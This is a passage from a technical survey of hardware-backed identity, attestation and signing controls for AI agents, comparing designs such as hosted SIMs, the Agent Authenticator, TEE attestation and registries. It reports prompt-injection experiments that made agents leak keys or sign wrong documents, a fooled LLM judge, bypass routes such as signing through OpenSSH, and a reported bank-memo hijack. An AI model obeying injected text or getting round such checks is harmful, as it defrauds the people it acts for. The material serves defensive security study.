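Barros (2025), in *Trusted Identities for AI Agents*, suggests keeping each agent's key in a hosted SIM. The phone company would store a profile for each agent in certified hardware. To log in to a service, the agent would send the service's challenge to the company's gateway, which would check the agent's permissions and forward the challenge to the SIM hardware. The key would stay in the hardware, and only the response would come back. The company could limit an agent to, say, ten logins a minute, log each one, and disable a compromised agent's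 profile without needing access to the agent itself.

This design largely moves the problem to the agent's login at the gateway. Barros assumes the agent and gateway authenticate each other with certificates, so the agent needs another private key for that connection. If the key is in software, a thief can copy it and call the gateway from elsewhere. Attestation could prevent this, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it is compulsory. The attestation token is optional in the description of a login request, whereas according to the security analysis the gateway will act only for an agent in an approved environment.

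Barros also lists "no key exposure to the application layer" as an advantage over TPMs, but TPMs do not expose their keys either. A more distinctive advantage is that phone companies already recognise one another's SIMs worldwide, whereas TPMs have no comparable system of trust between companies. But a SIM normally authenticates with a secret shared with its phone company, so the bank would have to ask that company to confirm each login unless the SIM hardware also made ordinary digital signatures. Existing SIM standards assume a physical device with a radio and have no rules for issuing profiles to software or using them through a gateway. The proposal is conceptual and has no prototype.

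### The signing-oracle problem

An HSM signs for any program with the right access code, so cryptographers call it a signing oracle. This is especially risky with an AI agent, which takes some of its instructions from text written by strangers. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate authority tricks it into using that authority.

Sambrook and Sovio tested how much hardware storage helps by itself. They gave agents based on three language models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) ordinary jobs, such as reading and signing a contract, and hid instructions in the material. Some instructions told the agent to print a private key. This attack worked in 8 of 36 trials when the key was in a file. It could not work with the hardware-style keystore because there was no file to read.

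Other instructions were meant to make the agent sign the wrong document. In these trials, the agents used the keystore from the start, with all further checks switched off, and the attacks succeeded in 18 of 108 trials. The keystore's signatures on the attacker's documents were valid, so anyone checking them would have accepted them.

The success rate is specific to this set-up. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions without refusing, and they excluded a fourth model from the total because it obeyed only 1 of 48 injections. They ran these trials on the software imitation of an HSM, but a real HSM would have signed the same requests, since the agent sends them through the same interface.

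### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator uses a hardware key and restricts what the key may sign. It borrows from passkeys, the login keys that phones and laptops hold for people. A passkey works for only one website, and the browser, not the user, identifies the site requesting a login, so a convincing fake bank page cannot obtain a login for the real bank. Agents cannot use passkeys directly because a person must confirm each login, for example with a fingerprint.

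In this design, a separate background program, the authenticator, controls the keys and makes all signatures. The agent can ask it for a signature but never receives a private key. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation because anyone who takes over a program that both stores and uses a credential gets the credential as well. Its design allows the key to be stored in an ordinary file, the operating system's keychain or a TEE. Separation therefore keeps the key from the agent with or without hardware protection, which keeps the key from other software on the machine.

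The authenticator creates a different key for each service. The invoice agent would have one for the bank and another for the mailbox, and the mailbox key would not work at the bank. Each signature also covers the address of the service. The agent's runtime, the software that launches the agent and manages its network connections, reads this address from the live encrypted connection, and the language model cannot substitute another. If an injected message sends the agent to a fake bank site, the runtime reports the fake site's address, for which no key exists.

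A person then uses an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate that limits what each key may do. The mandate identifies the key by its thumbprint and lists the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, the minimum level of hardware protection and an expiry date. The importer's finance manager might let the agent pay known suppliers up to a certain amount and require approval for everything else.

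Registration follows the binding described above. The bank sends a nonce, the authenticator creates a key and returns an attestation report covering the nonce, and the manager signs the mandate. The bank checks the report and the mandate before storing the public key. For each later login, the bank sends a challenge, and the authenticator checks the mandate before signing. The bank then verifies the response. Its checks include its own address in the signed data, the freshness of the challenge, the signature, the mandate, and a counter that can reveal a clone. If all the checks pass, the bank issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key. An IETF (2026) draft for agent instances also ties access tokens to the instance's key, and it carries evidence about the agent's environment in a standard attestation format.

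If the action needs approval, the authenticator sends a description of it to the manager's phone. The manager's passkey signs a hash of that exact request, so the approval cannot authorise a different payment. This works the same whether the agent is on a laptop or in the cloud. An agent that moves between them gets a new key, not a copy of the old one, under an equal or narrower mandate.

A verifier translates each chip maker's reports into Ganesan's four levels of key protection, from AL0 (software keys) to AL3 (a TEE), so the bank does not have to understand every report format. A service could then require, for example, AL2 and human approval for publishing software. A developer's laptop typically reaches AL2, because its TPM or similar chip protects the key but not the agent. The scale gives more weight to isolating the agent than to resisting physical attack, so a key in a dedicated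 security chip ranks below one in a TEE, even where the chip would be harder to break open.

Malware with the same privileges as the invoice agent could not copy the agent's key, though it might get past the authenticator's software check and request signatures. If an invoice contains false bank details, the agent may still request a payment to the fraudster, and the request will carry the real bank's address. Only a mandate that restricts payees or requires approval for new ones can stop this payment.

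People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them, as Ganesan acknowledges. An ordinary passkey also signs a hash without displaying what the hash represents, so the manager has to trust the software that displays the description. If that software showed one payment and submitted the hash of another, the passkey would sign the hash of the payment the manager hadn't seen.

The design still has no full implementation, and Ganesan argues only informally that it meets its goals. The next steps are to build versions for a TPM, Apple's security chip and one TEE, and to check the protocol with software that systematically searches for attacks.

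### Fixing the document in advance

Sambrook and Sovio built and tested a keystore architecture that restricts signatures more tightly than a mandate, which permits a class of actions such as payments to known suppliers. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator registers the SHA-256 hash of the document the agent should sign. The agent cannot access the registration function. When it later requests a signature, a program in front of the keystore hashes the submitted document and refuses if the two values differ, so each registered hash permits exactly one document.

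With this check in place, none of the 108 attempts to get the wrong document signed succeeded. The registered hash also stopped every attack from a malicious MCP server that gave the agent misleading descriptions of its tools. Without protection, such descriptions redirected the signature in 9 of 9 trials with one model and 8 of 9 with another. How the attacker persuades the model makes no difference, because the program compares only the document.

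The operator often cannot know the document in advance. If a programmer asks an agent to find and fix a bug, the fix does not exist until the agent has written it. In such cases, the architecture asks a person to approve the signature. In tests, this reduced successful attacks to zero, from 26 of 30 trials with one model and all 30 with another. But nobody was there to answer the approval requests, and the system treated silence as refusal. In the test of legitimate work, the software approved such requests automatically. The experiments therefore show that the system reliably requests approval, but not whether a busy person would spot a bad request.

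Before asking a person for approval, the system has a second language model compare the user's original request with the action and the file name. This judge was easy to fool. When the user had asked for "contract.txt", it blocked every attack in 60 trials where the attacker substituted "appendix_b.txt", but none where the attacker called the file "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio keep the judge only to reduce the number of approval requests, and base their guarantees on the hash comparison and human approval.

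All these checks run in software in front of the keystore, so they work only if the agent has no other route to the key. In the researchers' own set-up, standard tools such as OpenSSH can use the keystore directly, and an agent that could run shell commands might sign through them without being checked. The paper therefore requires separate keys for people's tools and for the agent. The recipient cannot tell which route produced a signature, because either way it is an ordinary signature with no attestation report attached. A service using the Agent Authenticator would at least receive evidence of the key's protection and a copy of the limits on its use.

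Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending the idea to payments by fixing the amount and recipient before an agent reads an invoice. The importer could take both from the purchase order. New bank details in the invoice would then fail the comparison, even if the model accepted them. Genuine changes, such as a corrected price or a supplier's new account, would also fail, and someone at the importer would have to check each one.

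## Design studies: proving which software, model and instructions an agent runs

If the importer registers the expected amount and payee in advance, the invoice agent's key will not sign a different payment. The bank still knows little about the agent requesting the signature. A TEE gives the bank a hash of the agent's program, but the payments also depend on a language model, standing instructions, tools, notes from earlier jobs and the invoice itself. Somebody at the importer could switch to a cheaper model, or delete the instruction never to pay a new account without asking, and the program's hash might stay the same.

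### What a hash can cover

A verifier can check a hash only if someone has computed the correct value beforehand. A chip maker can do this for firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, but nobody can do it for a conversation that hasn't happened yet.

| Layer | When it changes | Can anyone know the right hash in advance? | What a match proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | When the chip maker issues a patch | Yes, the maker | The chip runs a known version |
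| Runtime (operating system, libraries, agent program) | At each software update | Yes, whoever approves the build | The machine loaded that build |
| Model weights | At retraining or fine-tuning | Yes, if the model runs on the attested machine | The agent loaded those weights |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | When someone edits it | Yes, for fixed text | The agent started with those instructions |
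| Tools | When the operator adds one, or its supplier changes the code | Only for the list, the descriptions and local code | The agent started with that list |
| Memory | After almost every task | No | At most, that nobody altered what the agent saved |
| Current conversation | With every message | No | Which text the agent received |

MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026) similarly separates evidence about the platform and the static application image from evidence about runtime state, which covers the operating system's kernel and running processes.

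The middle rows are harder to prove than they look. If the operator's system prompt includes today's date, its hash changes every day, so the operator has to hash the template and the code that fills it in instead. A tool on another company's server can start behaving differently while its name, description and address stay the same. Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the set of tools when the agent starts and including their code in the TEE's measurement. The bank could then check from one report that the agent has these tools and no others. They offer this as a speculative extension, and a match would show that someone had approved the tools' code, but not how carefully they had read it.

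Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, object to weight hashes for another reason: an agent that keeps learning on the job changes its own weights, so an identifier based on their hash would stop matching after the first update. They instead hash only what the operator has authorised the agent to do, leaving out its weights, memory and skills.

### Who computes the hash

Anyone can copy a hash, so the bank needs to know which program computed it. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) addresses shared credentials in applications that run several agents in one process.

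Goswami's remedy gives each agent an identifier, which is a checksum of its prompt, tools and configuration. The operator registers this checksum with the authorisation server. When the agent needs to call an outside service, a small library inside its process, the shim, recomputes the checksum, notes which step of the approved workflow the application has reached, and requests a token for that one task. The server issues the token if the checksum and the step match its records. If an employee edits the invoice agent's prompt without registering the change, the agent gets no token. The shim also derives a separate proof-of-possession key for each agent, so one agent can't use another's token.

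Goswami reports that a Python prototype blocked every threat request in its tests and added under 2 milliseconds, but leaves the full evaluation to a later paper. The design's weak point is the shim, which Goswami assumes nobody can tamper with even though it runs on a machine outside the server's control. To prove its integrity, the shim sends its own checksum in a request header, so an attacker could replace it with one that sends the old checksum. An optional TEE profile could prevent this if the hardware measured the shim and the shim then measured the agent. Without that profile, the checksum can detect careless changes and attackers who control an agent but not the shim, but it can't detect tampering by the machine's owner.

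*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026), a draft by a Huawei engineer, makes hardware part of its design from the start. It adds fields for AI agents to EAT, an IETF format for attestation reports. The environment that loads the model has to report the model's hash, so the bank does not depend on the agent's description of itself. Other fields identify the training data, the owner, the rules for handling input, the services the agent may call and a list of its software components.

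The hardware can verify some of these fields better than others. A TEE can hash a file of weights, but it cannot check which data the model was trained on or whether the operator deletes invoices after each session. For fields it cannot check, the signature shows only that the statement was in the report, and the bank has to trust whoever wrote it. Messous also leaves the system prompt and the tools for a later version, so the draft covers the model and Agentic JWT covers the instructions. The February 2026 version has no text yet under "Security Considerations".

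TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) covers more of the agent in one signed record. The confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* describes a payments agent. It contains:

- the agent's SPIFFE identifier and a public key;
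- the model's provider, name, version and weights hash;
- the type of TEE and its measurement;
- a hash of the policy that limits the agent, and whether the system enforced it;
- the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript;
- evidence of how the software was built;
- a verifier's verdict.

The build evidence links an otherwise meaningless hash to the process that produced the software. The agent can present the verdict to the bank itself, as in the passport model. The sample has no separate field for the system prompt or memory. It includes an issue time but no nonce, so a bank that wants to know whether the agent is still running would have to challenge the key named in the record.

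*TRACE v0.1* is a developer preview that may still change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation counts nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE software package in ten weeks, but downloads do not show how many organisations use it or whether any bank checks the records.

### Many agents, models and owners in one report

An agent's parts often belong to different companies. In Messous's format, a report can contain other reports, each signed by the owner of one part (the platform, the agent or a model). A lead verifier checks the outer signature and passes the inner reports to specialist verifiers that have the right reference values. If one part fails, the whole report fails, unless the relying party's policy marks that part as non-essential.

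*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system in which one trusted platform measures everything. This Trusted Agent Platform runs many agents inside one confidential virtual machine (a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine). A separate confidential machine for each agent would be harder to scale, because each machine takes about 18 seconds to start and the AMD hardware supports only about 500 per server. In a simulation with 10,000 agents and a million prompts, half the tasks waited more than 1.8 seconds for a machine and one in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds.

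Omega separates its parts by processor privilege level. A small monitor runs at the highest level, the platform runs below it, and the agents and the language model run at the lowest. The platform checks each agent's tool calls and messages against a policy that the agent can't change. The model runs on a graphics processor with its own memory protection and attestation, because an ordinary confidential virtual machine doesn't protect graphics memory from the host.

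Before an agent starts, the platform measures its program, model, prompts and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the model), and combines the hashes into one identity. If two agents work together, such as one that analyses compliance records and one that fetches documents, the identity also covers the partner. Measuring all this for every action would be slow, so Bodea and colleagues use "differential attestation", in which the platform measures the hardware, the graphics processor and its own software once and reuses the result. Each new report adds only the parts that differ, such as the agent's image and its inputs and outputs.

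This makes a combined report practical, but the reused part is only as recent as the platform's last measurement. A flaw in the shared monitor or platform could also expose every agent in the machine. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as measured once it has passed the check, and they do not defend against its later compromise. Repeating the measurement during a session would address part of that gap.

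### When the model sits behind a company's API

Omega can hash the weights because the model runs on its own hardware. The importer's agent more likely sends each invoice to a model at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google through an API. In that case, the TEE contains the program that writes the requests, but the model that chooses the payee runs in another company's data centre.

For this case, Messous has the agent report a model identifier, which the verifier compares with a statement from the provider. The sample TRACE record names a Claude model and gives a hash of its weights. Anthropic does not publish those weights, so the agent's TEE could not compute the hash and would have to take it from Anthropic. Providers may have reasons to give inaccurate information. Sharif's IETF draft on signing models and their outputs lists the threat of a provider switching customers to a weaker model without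 telling them.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) accept the provider's word about its model and focus on the host, the party that runs the agent's own program. They cite cases in which developers impersonated their supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain. In VET (Verifiable Execution Traces), each agent has an identity document that lists its model, its tools, hashes of the code that writes requests and reads replies, and the method for checking each part. The agent's identifier is the hash of this document.

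The agent's owner then attaches evidence to every output. An execution trace is the sequence of model replies, tool calls and tool results, and a verifier accepts an output only if it appears in a valid trace. Grigor and colleagues show that the proofs for the parts can be combined into a proof for the whole, with a limit on whom it resists:

Adv(agent) = Adv(model) ∩ Adv(tool 1) ∩ Adv(tool 2) ∩ …

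Here Adv is the class of attackers against which a proof is secure. The combined guarantee holds only against attackers who belong to every proof's class, so someone who can break the TEE behind one price feed can falsify that part of the trace.

VET offers two ways to prove what passed between the agent and an API. In the first, the agent sends its request through a proxy running in a TEE. The proxy forwards the request and signs a record of the exchange. It handles the whole exchange in plain text, including the agent's API key, so a leak from the TEE would expose the key.

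The second uses a notarised transcript of a web connection encrypted with TLS, a protocol in which the two ends agree on secret session keys. The agent's side splits its share of the work with a notary, so neither can complete the session alone, but only the agent can read the contents. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short value that fixes its contents without revealing them. The agent can later show a verifier the relevant parts of the transcript while keeping its API key hidden. The API provider does not have to change anything.

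Grigor and colleagues timed both methods with a 500-byte request and a 1-kilobyte reply. The last three columns give the total time as a multiple of the direct call.

| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05 | 1.51 | 3.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09 | 1.37 | 3.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.93 |
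| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00 | 1.77 | 7.89 |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18 | 1.77 | 6.70 |

The notary's reported overhead is typically below three times. This holds for the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models exceed it. The overhead grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with each request, and it is proportionally larger for the fastest models because they spend the least time computing. Summarising older messages would keep the transcript shorter. Running the notary itself in a TEE, so that users need not simply trust its operator, added about 12% to a 32-message session.

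Grigor and colleagues built a demonstration trading agent that combines the two methods. It fetches market prices through the TEE proxy, because public data needs little secrecy, and consults Claude Haiku through the notary. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds using the proxy alone. The importer could accept that delay on every invoice.

A valid transcript shows that the provider's server gave this answer to this request, but not which weights produced the answer. The notary must also be honest, because anyone with its signing key can forge transcripts. VET has no freshness check, so a host can reuse an old proof. A host can also run the agent ten times and submit only the decision it likes. Grigor and colleagues therefore claim to authenticate outputs, and leave real independence from the host to future work.

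### Proving the computation without trusted hardware

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, replace the chip maker's signature with a mathematical proof. They use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a short proof that it ran correctly, without revealing private inputs. The agent's identifier is a commitment to its program *P*, much like a hash:

*C* = CommitProg(*P*).

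When the agent runs *P* on public input *x* and some private input and obtains output *y*, it also computes a proof π. Anyone can then evaluate Verify(*C*, *x*, *y*, π), which accepts only if the program that *C* identifies produces *y* from those inputs. (Verify also takes a public verification key, omitted here.) A host that substitutes different code cannot produce a valid proof for the registered identifier, even if it owns the machine and has opened the chip.

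The scheme also ties the agent to a person. The owner stores biometric data in the agent's configuration, and the agent checks whoever operates it against that data. A public blockchain records which verified person owns which agent. When the agent deals with another agent, it presents the execution proof and a signed credential listing what its owner permits.

Checking a proof takes milliseconds, according to Lin and colleagues. Grigor and colleagues estimate that producing one takes roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as running the program, and cite about 15 seconds for a neural network with 61,000 parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, so for now the method suits the code around the model, such as an identity check or a spending rule. The proof takes the model's answer as an input, and someone else has to vouch for that answer.

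An execution proof also can't establish where an input came from. It can show that the program compared two sets of biometric data and found a match, but a thief with a copy of the owner's data might supply that copy in place of a live reading. Execution proofs rule out substituted code, but they don't reveal clones, because the identifier depends only on the program and is the same for every copy.

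### The attested agent that follows a stranger's instructions

Slides from the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) report that in June 2026, text in the memo field of a €0.01 transfer hijacked an AI agent at the bank Bunq. The attacker did not need to alter the agent's software, weights, system prompt or tools, so all of them could still have matched their approved hashes. The slides call for moving such payment flows inside an attested TEE. That would protect the agent from the server's owner, but the TEE would still pass the memo to the model.

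Kurtz and Krawiecka explain why this problem is worse for agents than for older software. If a program's code fixes what it will do, attesting the code amounts to attesting the behaviour. An agent's next step depends on how a model responds to its latest input, which nobody can specify when the hardware takes the measurement. The other methods have the same limitation. If a poisoned invoice leads an agent to make a fraudulent payment, the VET trace is still valid, because the invoice is a genuine tool result and the payment is a genuine output. Agentic JWT's workflow check would stop an injected order to delete the mailbox if no approved step included that, but it would not stop the fraudulent payment, because paying invoices is an approved step.

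Attestation is still useful despite the objection, because hashes and traces address the developers who impersonated their own agents and a host that quietly edits a prompt. But attestation would not have stopped the GitHub MCP attack or Comment and Control. Defenders have three main replies.

They can *measure the context too*. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a signed format for an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning traces, designed to fit into attestation reports. If the importer loses money, an investigator could use such a record to find the invoice that carried the instructions, and the importer could not alter the record undetected. But the bank has no list of acceptable conversations to compare the record with, and it cannot learn what the text says from a hash alone. To prevent the loss, somebody has to read the record before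 the payment, and the importer may not want to send the bank its mail. A second model could read it instead, but the attacker's text might fool that model too, which is why Kurtz and Krawiecka would keep such a checker separate from the agent's context.

They can also *limit permissions*, so that a steered agent can do less damage. The limits have to be outside the model. When Microsoft's *Securing MCP* tested an agent protected only by safety instructions in its prompt, more than one in four attacks succeeded. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite an experiment in which two agents, told to authenticate each other, agreed that only one would authenticate the other.

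Hardware helps here because it can attest the limits on an agent. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes a checkpoint inside a TEE that allows, blocks or edits each tool call according to a written policy. The attestation report includes the policy's hash, so a bank can confirm that the importer did not swap in a looser one. According to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, OPAQUE argues that this kind of evidence was missing when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company points out that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. But the checkpoint covers only the calls that pass through it, so its record will show nothing wrong if an agent finds another route to the network.

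Qin and colleagues try to make the limit provable. The operator sets a ceiling on the effects an agent may have, such as writing certain files, reading secrets or sending data over the network, and the agent's identifier is a hash of its mandate, its prohibitions and this ceiling. A fixed gate estimates the effect of every proposed action and refuses any that exceeds the ceiling. It also checks combinations, because reading a secret and sending a message may each be harmless while sending the secret is not. Only an update signed by the operator can raise the ceiling. Over *n* checks, they prove that

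P(some action exceeds the ceiling) ≤ δ(gate, *n*) + δ(implementation) + δ(hash).

The three terms are the chances that the gate underestimates an effect, that someone bypasses the gate through a software flaw, and that someone defeats the hash. The bound does not depend on what the agent has learned or read, so it holds even for a completely misled agent.

This shifts the difficulty to the gate. In a test with 32 attacks, a filter that looked for forbidden names and phrases let 75% through. The strongest version, which checks each basic operation as it happens, let none through. Zero out of 32 is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%, even assuming that attackers choose at random, which they don't. Qin and colleagues say that nobody has yet built a reliable gate for arbitrary commands and scripts. Even a perfect gate would permit any harm below the ceiling. If the importer's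 rule is "pay known suppliers up to €10,000", injected text can still make the agent pay a known supplier twice.

Finally, the importer can *require human approval for each risky action*, for instance under a mandate that a manager has signed. This can catch a payment that no rule anticipated. It also slows the agent, and Lin and colleagues argue that confirming every step downgrades an agent to a tool. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that attackers may deliberately trigger many requests to wear the reviewers out. Even an alert manager can approve a fraudulent payment after checking the account number against the forged invoice, because the agent copied the number from that invoice. The manager has to compare it with something the attacker did not write, such as the bank details in the supplier's original contract.

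## Draft standards: registries that issue hardware-backed agent identifiers

The importer's manager can check a supplier's account number against an old contract, but the bank has nothing comparable for an agent it has never dealt with. If the bank already has an agreement with the importer, the two can register the agent's key directly. Without one, they need a third party to issue identifiers, and they have to trust that party not to give one owner a thousand of them. An owner with a thousand identifiers can mount what security researchers call a Sybil attack, such as sending spam from each identifier in turn or filling a rating site with praise from apparently unrelated agents.

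*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry in which each identifier in the top tiers uses up a physical chip. Christopher Drake, who runs the identity company 1id.com, has also written a companion for email, *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026). The registry proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and no IETF group has adopted it. Drake was aiming for the standards track in April 2026, but in version 05, dated 27 October 2026, he seeks only experimental status. That version expires on 30 April 2027.

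### Who would run the registry

Drake copies the division of labour behind domain names. A governance authority would set policy, accredit the other parties and keep a list of the chip makers whose certificates are accepted. A single registry operator would hold the master database. Competing registrars would check agents' hardware, enter the agents in the database and issue their access tokens.

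The importer could move its agent to another registrar and keep the identifier, and the old registrar normally could not prevent this. Nobody could delete an identifier or give it to another agent. The authority could stop a dishonest registrar from issuing tokens, but it could not deregister a dishonest agent, so each bank would have to decide whether to refuse it.

The single operator is a recent change. In the March version of the email draft, Drake let anyone with a domain name issue identifiers and let one device enrol with several issuers, so a chip could have as many identifiers as there were issuers. In the May version of the registry draft, Drake still allowed several registry operators and also let companies run their own namespaces. By October, Drake had replaced all of this with one worldwide index, because two independent registries would each give the same chip an identifier.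 A registry that enforces uniqueness is therefore hard to decentralise. As a safeguard, the operator would deposit encrypted copies of its data in escrow so that a successor could take over. The governance authority meant to supervise this does not exist yet.

An identifier looks like this:

urn:aid:global:id-qkckh-xxtcw-cxbvp-gpskg

The last part is 20 letters that the operator draws at random from 19 consonants, which gives 19²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, possibilities. Without vowels or digits, no identifier can spell a word or resemble a telephone number, and the operator discards draws with conspicuous patterns. Otherwise people might enrol agents in bulk and keep the attractive names. An owner who wants a readable name can register a separate handle, such as "crusty". If someone wins a dispute over a handle, the operator permanently retires it instead of awarding it to the winner, which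 removes the profit from squatting.

### What a registrar checks

For a server with a TPM, Drake requires the registrar to verify that the chip is genuine, that it holds the agent's signing key, and that nobody has enrolled it before.

1. The registrar obtains the maker's certificate for the chip's endorsement key and follows the signatures up to a root certificate on the approved list.
2. The registrar encrypts a random value with the public endorsement key. Only the chip can decrypt the value, and it doesn't release the result to the software around it. The registrar and the chip then derive a shared session key from this value and two nonces.
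3. The registrar sends two commands authenticated with the session key. In response to one, the chip rebuilds its endorsement key from a secret seed, and the registrar compares the result with the certificate. In response to the other, the chip creates the key with which the agent will sign. The chip authenticates both replies with the session key, which shows the registrar that the signing key was created inside this chip.
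4. The registrar computes the fingerprint *f* = SHA-256(public endorsement key) and sends it to the registry operator, who rejects the enrolment if *f* already belongs to another identifier or another signing key.

The process is simpler for a USB security token. The registrar reads the serial number from the maker's signed statement about the key and hashes it together with the maker's name.

An owner might still try to enrol one chip repeatedly by presenting a different key each time. Many TPMs hold several certified endorsement keys for different algorithms, so every registrar has to accept the same single type. Giving the TPM a new secret seed produces a new key, but that key has no certificate unless the maker issues one, and Drake's rules don't bind the makers. Retiring the old identifier doesn't free the chip for a new one, because the operator never releases a fingerprint. A firm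 that buys a used server may therefore never be able to use its TPM for a top-tier identifier.

An identifier can have several devices, so it remains usable after a server breaks if the importer enrolled a spare in advance. If the only device is lost, control of the identifier is permanently lost. Drake intends this, because otherwise an attacker could take over the identifier by claiming to have lost a device and enrolling a new one.

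After enrolment, the agent signs a fresh challenge whenever it needs a token from the registrar. Drake suggests that each token last five minutes. The token works only with the agent's key, and the bank has to look up which registrar currently serves the agent's identifier before accepting the token. None of these steps measures the agent's software, so malware on the importer's server could still use the chip to sign.

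### Five tiers

| Tier | Where the key is | Protection against copying | Limit on the number of identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | Physical TPM | Strong | One per TPM |
| Portable | Smart card or USB token | Strong | One per token |
| Enclave | Secure enclave, such as Apple's | Strong if the maker's attestation confirms it | None |
| Virtual | Virtual TPM or cloud key service | Depends on the cloud operator | None that binds the operator |
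| Declared | Ordinary software | None | None |

The tiers form three groups: sovereign with portable, enclave with virtual, and declared alone. All the devices behind an identifier must belong to the same group. An identifier can move up but not down, and moving up permanently disables its old keys, so that a software key cannot remain as a back door to a hardware-backed identifier.

Some platforms offer no attestation that an outside registrar can check, so the registrar may accept the first key it sees for the enclave tier. Drake's own registrar enrols Apple devices this way. Drake acknowledges that a software key could also be accepted, and forbids relying parties to treat the tier alone as proof that a key resists copying.

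Drake's ranking also differs from Ganesan's scale. Ganesan puts a TEE above a TPM because the TEE shields and measures the agent's code, while Drake ranks hardware by how hard it is to obtain many identities. Drake's ranking would normally put an agent in a measured TEE on a rented server in the middle group, below an unmeasured agent with a USB token. A bank that wants both shielded, measured code and identities that are hard to obtain in bulk can't rely on either scale alone.

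### What a thousand false identifiers cost

In the email draft, Drake estimates that a hardware identity costs an attacker roughly $20 to $2,000, depending on whether the attacker also needs a computer for each chip. The virtual TPM price in this table, one cent of rented computing time, is an assumption.

| What the service accepts | Price per identifier | Price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A physical TPM, each in its own computer | Up to $2,000 | Up to $2 million |
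| A USB token | $20 | $20,000 |
| A virtual TPM | $0.01 (assumed) | $10 |
| A software key | About $0 | About $0 |

An attacker will choose the cheapest route the service accepts. Since many tokens can share one computer, the price for the top group is closer to $20,000 than to $2 million. If the service also accepts virtual TPMs on equal terms, the price falls to $10, and a cloud company that creates its own virtual TPMs pays almost nothing.

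Whether $20,000 deters an attacker depends on how much they can earn from each identifier before services block it. An attacker who buys *N* identifiers at price *c* and earns *v* from each makes a profit of *N*(*v* − *c*). A spammer who earns an assumed $5 per identifier loses $15,000 on a thousand. A fraudster who gets one false invoice of $5,000 paid under each identifier makes $4.98 million, so the price of the tokens hardly matters. Uniqueness therefore works best against high-volume abuse that earns little per identifier.

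Attackers may not have to buy hardware. Drake concedes that someone who controls 10,000 infected computers can use their chips, though this yields 10,000 identifiers rather than the millions that software keys would allow. Each victim's chip would then remain tied to the attacker's identifier.

Using a corrupt registrar would cost an attacker even less, because the registrar could invent a thousand random fingerprints and report them as genuine chips. The central index detects only duplicates, so Drake writes that it "does not bound the damage from a dishonest Registrar". Audits might expose the fraud later, and the authority could then withdraw the registrar's accreditation. A registrar could also reserve the fingerprint of someone else's real chip, by mistake or on purpose, and the owner could then never enrol that chip.

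Honest operators pay the same price per identifier as attackers. The importer's twenty month-end copies of the invoice agent can share one identifier, because Drake identifies the accountable actor, not each running process. But if a hosting company runs a thousand customers' agents on one server, the server's TPM supports only one top-tier identifier. Separate ones for the other 999 agents would require 999 tokens, or $19,980 at $20 each, plus some way of connecting them. Partitioning an HSM wouldn't help, because the partitions don't count as separate devices.

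If agents that share a chip send email with direct proof of their hardware, they all show the same fingerprint, and one spammer damages the reputation of every other agent on the chip. Drake sees this as an incentive for hosting companies to police their customers, but innocent customers suffer too. The chip's speed also limits how many agents can share it. At the 341 milliseconds per signature that Sambrook and Sovio measured, a thousand agents would need 341 seconds for one round of renewals, longer than their five-minute tokens last.

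### Privacy, and what it costs to restore it

In the direct mode of the email draft, every recipient sees a hash of the public key built into the sender's chip. The hash stays the same for the life of the device, whether the agent sends email, calls a web service or talks to another agent. Two suppliers could compare logs and discover that the same machine had been negotiating with both. Drake warns that governments could use these hashes to work out which organisation runs an agent, and that platforms could unmask agents that protect whistleblowers or journalists' sources. If one assistant agent writes for several people, recipients can also link those people to one another.

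Drake considers this acceptable for automated senders but not for people's personal mail. Drake's earlier draft, from February 2026, addressed email senders in general and had no such restriction in its stated scope. By March, Drake was forbidding ordinary mail programs from enabling the direct mode by default.

The October registry draft keeps chip fingerprints out of public lookups and requires the operator to encrypt them. Each token still contains the agent's permanent identifier, so a bank and a mail provider can use it to match their records. An attacker who broke into the registry could also learn which chip belongs to which agent.

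Using a separate key for each service, as Ganesan's authenticator does, prevents a bank and a mail provider from matching an agent's records by key. It also makes agents harder to count, because one chip can generate a thousand keys, and a service that sees only the keys cannot tell that they came from one device. To count agents, someone has to keep a list that connects the keys, and that party can then link the agent's activities.

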